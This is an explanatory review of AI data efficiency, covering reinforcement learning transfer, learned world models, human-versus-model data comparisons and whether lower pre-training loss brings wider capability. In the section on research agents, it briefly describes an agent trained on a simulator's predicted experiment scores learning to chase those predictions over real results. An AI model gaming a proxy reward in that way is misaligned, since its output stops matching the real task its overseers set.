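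The middle position fits the evidence best, but how far reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve remains unclear. If each round of training makes slightly harder problems solvable, many rounds could make much harder ones solvable. The experiments by Yue, Chen, Cai and their colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly short training runs, so they don't establish a firm limit on what a frontier lab can achieve.

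### From programming to mathematics

RLVR would relieve more of the data shortage if training a model in a subject with a good checker also improved it in subjects without one. Many published tests of transfer are much less demanding than this. Yue and colleagues' "out-of-domain" test, for example, was another set of mathematics problems.

Chen and colleagues' results show this transfer to nearby tasks. After ordinary RLVR, single-attempt accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on problems like those in training, by 11 on harder olympiad problems, and by 3.4 on the 2025 AIME. Some of the improvement came from presenting answers in the format the checker accepts, which a model can learn without getting better at mathematics. The original model's scores rose when the team accepted a correct answer anywhere in the response, provided it was in the required box.

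Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, tested transfer to a less similar subject by training models on programming and testing them on both programming and mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on real competition problems stopped improving early, and using 81,000 problems instead of 25,000 helped little in either subject.

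The team then had a larger model, the teacher, write new problems in sequences of six. After each problem, the teacher received a student model's success rate on it and made the next version harder or easier. In one sequence, the student solved a puzzle about combinations of dice in 87.5% of its attempts. The teacher added a limit on the number of dice, and the success rate fell to 25%.

Adding 20,000 of these problems to the 25,000 real ones, without training for longer, improved programming in all three models tested and mathematics in two. The mixture also did better than 81,000 real problems on most of the programming tests. As with rewritten documents, some of the benefit may have come from the teacher's own training data. But the comparison suggests that 20,000 well-chosen problems can help more than 56,000 additional real ones.

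### Does a wider range of environments help?

An environment is the setting in which a model acts, together with its rules and checker. It could be a set of programming exercises, a command line or a simulated office. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that researchers use "environment scaling" for very different things, from collecting more attempts at the same tasks to building environments with different rules. Only environments with new rules test whether a model can cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

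Sancaktar and colleagues tested the effect of using more varied programming problems. They based some machine-written problems on solutions to real competition problems, and others on random pieces of open-source code, which gave more variety. At equal difficulty, adding the more varied problems led to better programming results in an 8-billion-parameter model. The team suggests that the variety or structure of the problems, not just their number, limits progress. But the comparison changed only the source of the problems, so it doesn't show whether environments with new rules would help.

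*SPADE* (2026) summarises several other projects with similar results. SCALER turned competition programming problems into reasoning exercises, and models' mathematical reasoning improved as the exercises became more numerous and varied. Endless Terminals generated 3,255 command-line tasks. Performance improved as the number of tasks grew, and the improvement carried over to TerminalBench 2.0, a separate test. But that test also uses the command line, so its basic rules were the same as in training.

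The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks within one family of environments from extending training across different domains and applications. The Endless Terminals result belongs to the first approach. The second is more relevant to wide generalisation, but the evidence there is less encouraging. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* observes that the performance of language agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) often collapses when the rules change.

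Forethought considers generalisation from reinforcement learning "fairly limited" so far. If it stays limited, automating AI research might require separate training data for most parts of the work, including many purpose-built environments. Labs already pay for such environments, and limited transfer would explain why they need so many. RLVR would then fill gaps in coverage one at a time, much as buying expert data does, though it would need fewer human-written solutions for each gap.

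### Practising inside a learned simulation

RLVR is model-free, meaning the learner has no separate simulation of its surroundings to practise in. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns such a simulation, called a world model, from real experience. It can then try out actions in it, so it needs less real experience but more computation.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to 26 Atari video games. The system converts the screen into a compact list of numbers and learns to predict how each action will change that list and what reward will follow. Before it acts, it uses these predictions to compare several possible sequences of moves. It then trains itself to choose the moves that rank best in this search. As its predictions improve, it also revisits old experience to better estimate what each situation was worth.

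The system had 100,000 moves in each game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median 1.29. The average is high partly because the system scored above 12 in two games, Breakout and Demon Attack. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games.

Compared with people, the system did worst in two games that require long exploration before any reward. In Private Eye, where the player searches a city for clues, it scored 99.8 points against a human score of 69,571. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road to earn a point, it scored 0 against 29.6. An agent that never reaches a reward has no success to learn from, however well it plans, and RLVR has the same difficulty with very hard problems. The system's predecessor scored 21.8 in Freeway, though, so the difficulty can be overcome in that game.

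Wang and colleagues also got good results on 40 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. Their learning algorithm works across many tasks, but they trained a new network for each one. The result shows that an agent can learn a new task from little experience, but not whether it could play a game it had never practised.

### Minecraft without playing Minecraft

The Dreamer systems are another family of model-based learners. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human examples or a planned series of lessons. It practised in the real game and found diamonds within 100 million steps. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, went further with Dreamer 4, which learned entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human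 play. Its training had three phases:

1. The model learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. It learned to predict the actions that players took when working towards particular goals, and the rewards for reaching them.
3. It practised inside its own simulation. Reinforcement learning improved its choice of actions while the simulation itself stayed fixed.

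Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% of them, whereas experienced human players take 20 minutes on average to get one. It made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of games. An agent built from Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images, did so in 11%. VPT, an earlier OpenAI system trained on about 100 times as much video, rarely got beyond making sticks. Dreamer 4 therefore made much better use of its data, but it was still unreliable and relied on a fixed sequence of prompts specifying which item to get next.

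The team also tested how well the simulation generalised. Recordings of people's screens are much easier to find than recordings of their keystrokes, so the team gave the model all 2,541 hours of video but the players' actions for only 100 of them. On two measures of image accuracy, the simulation still achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that a full set of actions would have given.

In a harder test, the model was given actions only from the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and video without actions from the game's two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, which look very different. In those dimensions, it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement, so it could apply what it had learned about the controls to places where it had seen no actions. But when Hafner and colleagues left out video of the Nether, the model simulated it poorly, so it still needed data on what the place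 looked like.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, warns against counting only real experience in such systems. AlphaZero learned from 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the other 40 million or so internally, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important to understanding how it learns. For a lab with plenty of computing power and little data, however, replacing real experience with simulated experience is what matters.

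### Could language models practise in the same way?

The essay Byrnes was answering argues that nobody has yet built a world model general enough to train a frontier language model across everything it does. A Minecraft simulation has to cover one game with one set of controls, whereas a simulation for an office assistant would have to cover thousands of programs and websites, and the people who reply to the assistant's emails.

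For many RLVR tasks, a simulation would also be pointless. As a reader of the essay noted, running a program or moving some files often takes less compute than having a huge neural network predict the result. A learned simulation is more attractive when the real thing is slow, expensive or risky. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes one such case, in which a language model predicts the outcome of a machine-learning experiment so that an AI research agent doesn't have to run it. But the agent then learns to get high predicted scores, which may differ from the real ones. If the predictions are too high for some type of experiment, training will lead the agent to propose more experiments of that type.

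*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, is a substantial step towards a general simulation. Its language models simulate seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search, software engineering and Android phones. Agents improved after practising in about 4,000 simulated environments. The simulation also led to better results than training in real environments alone, because it can create difficulties on demand, such as a search that returns only part of the answer. Learning to predict how environments respond was also useful preparation, improving later performance on seven tests of agents.

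Small errors are a particular problem in long tasks. If a simulation gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Dreamer 4's simulation stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds because it has no memory of earlier frames. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) tackles this by having the simulating model look up recorded interactions and track what has changed. In nine environments, this made the simulation more consistent over long interactions than ordinary prompting did, and more of the agent's actions remained valid when replayed in the real environment.

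These simulations need a great deal of data themselves. *Qwen-AgentWorld* used more than 10 million recorded interactions, and *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* requires recordings of the system it imitates. To simulate work that nobody has recorded, a lab would first have to record it, unless its world model could predict unfamiliar surroundings much better than Dreamer 4 predicted the Nether.

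## How much less data do people need than models, and why?

A large model trains on roughly 100,000 times more language than a person has heard or read by adulthood, though the size of the gap depends on what counts as data. Prior knowledge and brain size explain part of it. Researchers disagree about whether more computing power could close the rest, or whether that will take a kind of learning algorithm nobody has found yet.

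### A million times less?

In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel assumes that people take in about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. The arithmetic is correct, since 18 years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words. Patel compares this with training sets of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a million-fold.

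That is at the high end. Two hundred million words are about 267 million tokens, and DeepSeek trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, about 124,000 times as many. Even 200 trillion tokens would be only 750,000 times as many, and the biggest current models use tens of trillions, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026).

The table uses common estimates of how many words children have heard by a given age. The last row uses 100 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range of tens to hundreds of billions for language and sensory experience together.

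| What the person has taken in | Tokens | Ratio to 33 trillion | Ratio to 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million words, by age 5 | 67 million | 500,000 | 3 million |
| 100 million words, by age 12 | 133 million | 250,000 | 1.5 million |
| 200 million words, by age 18 | 267 million | 120,000 | 750,000 |
| Language and senses, by age 18 | 100 billion | 330 | 2,000 |

These ratios compare how much data people and models receive, but not the abilities they gain from it. A large model has learned more facts than any person and predicts the next token of ordinary text better than people do, yet it may be worse at learning an unfamiliar job. A fairer test is to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and measure how much it learns.

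### What a model learns from a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits how much text language models can train on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 10 million words for one of the 2026 English tracks and 100 million for the other. Since 2025, the organisers have also capped the total text a model sees, counting repeats, at about ten times those amounts. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that no child hears the same material hundreds of times, and that unlimited repetition favoured teams with more computing power.

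The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. GPT-BERT, the best BabyLM model reviewed in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children handle syntax much as adults do.

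For common grammar, then, the gap between people and models is far smaller than 100,000-fold. The gap is much wider for rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Bazin and colleagues report that small models don't follow this kind of rule. GPT-2, an older design that only predicts the next token, was hardly better than chance at forming questions, whether it was trained on 10 million words or 50 million.

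The latest results show similar weaknesses. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the standings for the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026. Their own entry, developed by an automated research system, led with 42.25, and the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. The score isn't a percentage of human ability, because it averages nine very different measures, including how well a model predicts human reading times.

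The individual tests are more informative. On questions about physical common sense, the winning team's two models and the eight best from other entrants scored between 36.1% and 40.7%, while guessing would give 37.5%. On a test of keeping track of objects as they moved between boxes, the same models scored between 16.6% and 29.4%. The 2025 version of that test offered five possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 20%.

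Charpentier and colleagues also found that models trained on so little data don't reliably develop in-context learning. They cite evidence that the internal circuits it requires form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 10 to 20 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood. With current methods, a model trained on only as much language as a person encounters would probably lack this ability.

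### Evolution as earlier training

One explanation is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pre-training for people. Patel replies that the genome is far too small to hold the result. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it could store at most 750 megabytes. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1.6 terabytes, about 2,000 times as much. The connections a person has learned must therefore form during life.

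The genome could still hold a good learning procedure, a plan for the brain's basic wiring, and the drives that make some experiences rewarding. Curiosity is plausibly one of those drives. AI agents with a built-in reward for novelty have beaten a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari collection, including some in which agents without such a reward rarely find anything useful. But the agents with the reward needed far more practice than people do.

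The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that children also inherit constraints on which grammars they will consider. Such constraints could fit in the genome and would explain why children learn to form questions from so few examples. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither prove nor refute this theory. Models without built-in grammar have not matched children on the same amount of data, but a better one might.

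Patel's second reply is that even if evolution explains why pre-training takes so much data, it doesn't explain why models need so much more for each further skill. An experienced programmer doesn't need 100 teachers to learn a new programming language, but labs pay hundreds of experts to teach a pre-trained model one skill.

This comparison leaves out in-context learning, which often lets a frontier model use an unfamiliar software tool after reading its instructions once. Patel's point therefore applies best to skills that take long practice or that the model must keep after the conversation ends.

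### Sensory experience

Children also see, hear and touch things while they learn to talk, so counting words alone leaves out most of their data. An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026 estimates from measurements of guinea pig retinas that human eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of information a second. At that rate, a 12-year-old would have received 2.4 × 10^15 bits over 200 million waking seconds. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at four bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits, about a fifteenth as much.

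By this measure, the child has had more data than the model. But the extra data doesn't seem to explain why people learn so efficiently. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. Yet people born blind, and even those who are also deaf, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly needed. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

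These cases are strong evidence against explanations based on the quantity of sensory data. They don't show that experience of the physical world is unimportant, because a blind child still handles objects and moves around. A fairly small amount of such experience may be enough to give words their meaning.

Adding images has shown little benefit in BabyLM. Half of the training text in its multimodal track comes with images, but Charpentier and colleagues report generally higher scores in the text-only track. The design of the multimodal track may partly explain this, and captioned still images are a poor imitation of a child's surroundings.

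### Prior knowledge

People bring knowledge from the rest of their lives to almost every new task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps. They gave 40 people no instructions and asked them to play a simple game in which a character climbs ladders and avoids enemies to reach a princess. Players needed about 3,000 key presses to finish. When the researchers changed the graphics so that nothing looked familiar, 40 other players needed about 6,500. A reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million actions for either version.

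The main experiment used several versions of a larger game in which players had to collect a key and reach a door. The layout and shortest route were the same in every version, but each version's appearance or controls were designed to stop players from using one particular kind of prior knowledge. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
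|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Unusual key presses needed to climb ladders | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background disguises platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Harmful objects look attractive, and useful ones look dangerous | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders that also all look different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
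| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

General expectations were more useful than specific ones. Players coped fairly well without knowing what a key or spike looked like, as long as they could see that there was something to investigate. When all the visual clues were hidden, they explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. The 20-minute average may therefore understate the difficulty.

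To check whether the changes had simply made the screen harder to interpret, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent on similar versions of the small game. Most of the changes made no difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. It took nearly twice as long only when things that worked the same way no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network inherently tends to treat similar images in the same way.

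Prior knowledge explains a large part of the gap between people and the agent in games. Hiding the visual clues made people 11 times slower. In the small game, though, the agent had needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people, so it would still need about 120 times as many if people slowed down by the same factor there. Some of that remaining gap also comes from prior knowledge, because players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character, and that games have goals.

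Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues put a princess in plain view and hid rewards elsewhere. All the human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Prior knowledge explains less of the gap for language, because Patel's 200 million words already include everything a person has heard since birth. A teenager may learn to drive quickly because of 16 years of earlier experience, but that doesn't explain how they learned so much in only 16 years.

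### Learning by acting

People may need less data than models partly because they choose more useful data. A child can ask about whatever puzzles them, try something, and find out at once if it was wrong. In pre-training, a model is trained on a fixed collection of text, much of which covers things it has already learned.

Results from BabyLM give this idea some support. Bazin and colleagues report that ordering the text from simple to complex by hand does not consistently help, but that adapting the order to what the model has learned so far can make a substantial difference. Direct feedback has worked less well. In a track introduced in 2025, a larger model could correct the student model's writing or reply to it. Some entries beat the organisers' baseline, but scores were generally lower than in the ordinary 100-million-word track, even though the larger models had been trained on far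 more text.

The contrast is sharper in robotics. Patel notes that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. According to Potter, companies make many of these recordings by having an operator move the robot through a task, and the model learns to predict the operator's next movement. The model learns what a skilled person does, but it doesn't get to make and correct its own mistakes.

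People can also learn by imagining what would happen if they acted, much as model-based agents practise inside a simulation. But Byrnes points out that someone replaying a memory or playing chess in their head usually isn't paying attention to much else. Mental practice takes time away from new experience, so a person can't play anywhere near the millions of practice games that such agents do. A reader suggested that the brain might run many fast simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes considers this implausible.

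### Would a brain-sized model need much less data?

Patel estimates that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) and that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain is about 20 times larger than these models. Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, so the brain's size might explain why people learn from so little data.

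As Patel argues, the Chinchilla law puts a limit on this effect. Start with a model that has the best balance of size and text for its computing budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the original advice on this balance holds up under changes to the analysis. At that point, using 1% more parameters and 1% less text leaves the loss unchanged. The extra parameters reduce the size penalty, A/N^a, by a% of its value, and the missing text raises the data penalty, B/D^b, by b% of its value. These two changes must cancel out:

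a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

so

A/N^a = (b/a) × B/D^b

The two penalties therefore add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. If the model then becomes infinitely large, the size penalty disappears. A smaller amount of text, D', gives the same loss as before when

B/D'^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

which means that

D/D' = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants (a = 0.3392, b = 0.2849) give a result of 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. The corrected values from Besiroglu and colleagues (a = 0.3478, b = 0.3658) give 7.1.

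For a model that is s times larger instead of infinitely large, a fraction s^(−a) of the size penalty remains, so the saving is

D/D' = (1 + (b/a) × (1 − s^(−a)))^(1/b)

| Increase in model size | Saving in text, original constants | Saving in text, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 20 times | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Infinite | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

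By this calculation, a brain-sized model would need about a quarter of the text that an ideally balanced 5-trillion-parameter model needs, which would reduce a 124,000-fold gap to about 30,000-fold. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, but the limit of seven or eight applies regardless.

For a human amount of language, 267 million tokens, the formula with the corrected constants gives a loss of about 3.5 even for an infinitely large model. That is equivalent to guessing among 35 equally likely tokens, compared with about seven for Chinchilla. This estimate extrapolates far below the 5 billion tokens at which Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments began, but it is close to the limit of 3.43 that Kim and colleagues estimated for a single model with 200 million tokens of different text.

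A very large model with very little text is exactly the kind of case in which the Chinchilla law is least reliable. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that its errors grow as size and data become unbalanced, because it treats their effects as independent. They raised the sum of the two penalties to a further power, k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

On two large sets of training runs, this predicted the losses of models outside the fitted range more accurately. The argument above still holds, because two models have equal loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, and the condition for the best balance is the same. Only the constants change, but with the new ones, size can explain less of the gap. The maximum saving falls from 14 times under the Chinchilla equation to 7.7 times under the new one for one set of runs, and from 8.1 to 2.7 for the other.

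With strong regularisation, Kim and colleagues found a size exponent of 1.02, three times Chinchilla's. Larger models therefore brought faster gains, but the size penalty also shrinks sooner, and once it has gone, extra parameters no longer help. Using 1.02 for a, and 0.235 for b, from the middle of their range for the data exponent, lowers the maximum saving to about 2.4. This is only a rough check, since the two exponents come from separate fits.

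Their work does weaken the limit in another way. The limit assumes a fixed training method, but regularisation and ensembles reduce the data penalty itself. Multiplying their largest estimated gain, 5.17, by the 7.1-fold gain from infinite model size gives about 37. This figure is generous because it counts some of the benefit of larger models twice, but it would still leave a gap of more than 3,000-fold.

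Another objection, from a reader of Patel's essay, is that the limit applies to loss, while abilities can change abruptly as loss falls. A much larger model might become far better at learning from a few examples even if its pre-training needed only seven times less text. The formula doesn't rule this out, and the late appearance of the circuits for in-context learning shows that such thresholds exist. But there is no evidence yet of a threshold beyond which models learn new skills as quickly as people.

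### A missing algorithm or more computation?

Byrnes believes the brain uses a kind of learning algorithm that AI researchers have not yet discovered, probably a form of model-based reinforcement learning. Byrnes guesses that, with the right algorithm, a single gaming graphics card could train an AI to human level from scratch. That guess rests mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, with the brain's data efficiency as secondary evidence.

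The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap has more ordinary causes. People rely on years of earlier learning, their brains are larger than today's models, and labs have had little reason to economise on text while it was cheap. The essay predicts that familiar methods, such as learned simulations, replaying past experience and synthetic data, will close most of the remaining gap. Nearly all of these methods use more computation for each example, so by its estimate, training a human-level AI would take at least 1,000 times the computation a gaming card can provide.

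Byrnes accepts that the brain might in principle be like an enormous language model, but thinks the evidence is against it. People keep learning throughout life, they don't learn by pure imitation, as a model does in pre-training, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

Self-driving cars were the main test case in their exchange. According to the essay, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its self-driving system while supervising it, and Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total would take roughly 4,000 times as many hours as a 16-year-old has been awake, and Waymo's roughly 80 times, though the companies don't necessarily train on all of that driving.

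The essay's explanation is that the network has to fit inside the car. A small network needs more data than a large one to reach the same performance. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. A lack of simulated practice can't be the reason, because both companies already train their systems in learned simulations.

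Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's data. In the fairer comparison Byrnes proposes, an existing general-purpose learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes says that no current algorithm would become a competent driver this way, and argues that if one could, somebody would already have used it, because this would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Byrnes doesn't accept that the only obstacles are the cost of computation and the size of the car's computer.

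The essay's author conceded that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for building simulations that transfer to new situations and for learning continuously. But the author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, which learned Atari games from two hours of play, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer.

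Two years is much less than a teenager's total experience, but hundreds of times more driving practice than a learner gets. Success would therefore show that existing methods can be data-efficient overall, but not that they can use general experience to learn a new skill in 30 hours of practice, which is what Byrnes asked for. The limited size of the car's computer also does little to explain the lack of a demonstration, since researchers could run a much larger network in a data centre and let it drive a simulated car. But nobody appears to have tried Byrnes's test with a network anywhere near the size of the brain, so the cost of doing so could still be why no algorithm has passed it.

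## Do models trained to use data better generalise further?

The evidence so far doesn't show that models trained to use data better generalise further. A model with lower loss usually does better on a wide range of tests, but models with almost identical losses can differ greatly in ability. Strong regularisation has led small networks to learn exact rules in arithmetic, but it is unclear whether this also happens in large language models. Even a network that has learned a rule can fail when a question combines facts in an unfamiliar way.

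### Comparing models with equal loss

Researchers usually train one model with a new method and another with an old method on the same text, then compare their losses. If the new method's model has a lower loss and does better on unfamiliar tasks, the lower loss might be the whole reason, and an ordinary model trained on more text might have improved just as much. A decisive test would compare two models with equal loss, one trained with a data-efficient method and the other with an ordinary method on more text.

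Researchers could test this using ensembles like those Kim and colleagues trained. The best of these, trained on 200 million tokens, had a multiplier of 3.75, so an ordinary model would need about 750 million tokens to match it. Researchers could compress such an ensemble into a single model, find an ordinary model of the same size and loss, and test both on material unlike web text, such as a programming language invented for the purpose or a board game with new rules. If the data-efficient model learned these from fewer examples, its training would have given it an ability that loss doesn't measure. If the two did equally well, the method would reduce the amount of training text needed but not help the model generalise further.

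The data-efficient model could also do worse, because it would have seen only about a quarter as many different passages and therefore fewer rare facts. The tests would have to supply every fact they required, or they would measure which facts each model had seen as well as how well it generalised.

The main studies of data-efficient pre-training don't make this comparison. Chen and colleagues, who altered their training text to reduce overfitting, judged their methods mainly by loss on held-out text. They also used five sets of common-sense and science questions, but warned that the scores are noisy for a model with only 150 million parameters. Kim and colleagues came a little closer with their mathematics ensemble, which narrowly beat a single model trained on far more text. However, they tested both on mathematics, the subject of the training text.

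Some older research suggests that the two models would perform equally well. Du (2024) evaluated language models on 12 sets of tasks and found that pre-training loss predicted their scores regardless of model size or amount of data. A large model trained on less text therefore did about as well as a small one trained on more if their losses were equal. On some tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all of these tasks. However, using a larger model is only the simplest way to save text, and the pattern might not hold for other ways, such as heavy regularisation or ensembles.

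*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Hong Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that models with the same loss can perform differently on later tasks. In experiments on simplified, artificial datasets, performance differed when the researchers kept training after the loss had stopped falling, used a larger model, or changed the training algorithm. The better models tended to lie in "flat" regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Data-efficient recipes also use long training and large models, so they might bring benefits that the loss doesn't measure. The experiments don't show how large those benefits would be with real text.

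### Loss and capability at OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports some of the evidence, including that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's held-out code and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

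These figures fit the idea that lower loss brings wider ability, but OpenAI improved other parts of training over the same period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 is much more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 153. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses to each other, but they score 138 and 159.

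Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki in December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published Anthropic's loss curve and compared OpenAI's losses with capability scores. The table takes the post's figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and adds Epoch AI's public scores as a check.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index (90% interval) |
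|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores about 20 points higher on both versions of the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o1 and o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same pattern in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper one.

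Pre-training loss describes a model before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. The comparison therefore shows that models with equal loss can have very different abilities, but it doesn't show that lower loss is useless. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o uses extended reasoning, and GPT-4.5 scores about nine points higher. Some of that gain may come from better post-training, since GPT-4.5 came out nine months later.

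DeepSeek's releases are a cleaner example because four of them share the same pre-trained model. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 in its original version and 137.1 in the March 2025 version. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scores 139.7 in its original version and 142.0 in the May 2025 version. All four started from the same pre-training loss, so later training accounts for the spread of about nine points.

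### How much progress comes with lower loss?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the progress in open models happens without any improvement in prediction. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It fits an equation of the form

score = c − m × log-perplexity + 6.9 × years

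Log-perplexity is another name for loss, and c and m are constants. The equation explains 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch index. It implies that scores rise by 6.9 points a year among models with equal loss (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that progress (interval 35% to 75%) was independent of loss.

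The other half of the progress came with lower loss, which somewhat supports the view that better prediction brings wider ability. But the fit can't show that lower loss caused the progress. Labs often improve their pre-training, data, reinforcement learning and model design in the same release, and if gains from the other changes coincide with lower loss, some of them are counted in the equation as effects of lower loss.

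The analysis does answer critics' objection that recent models do well on OpenAI's test, which consists of code, because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. A model's loss on one kind of text may therefore be a reasonable guide to its loss on others, though models are trained on all of these kinds of text.

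Capability also doesn't seem to have kept pace with improvements in loss in 2026. Epoch AI's scores show nothing like the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss. They rose from 153.3 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, or about 13 points a year, while the frontier of reasoning models had been advancing by 14 points a year. The intervals around these scores are wide enough to allow for a modest acceleration, and a one-point gain may not represent the same increase in ability at every level of the index.

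According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesises that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning would score higher on the index, but its pre-training loss wouldn't reflect this skill.
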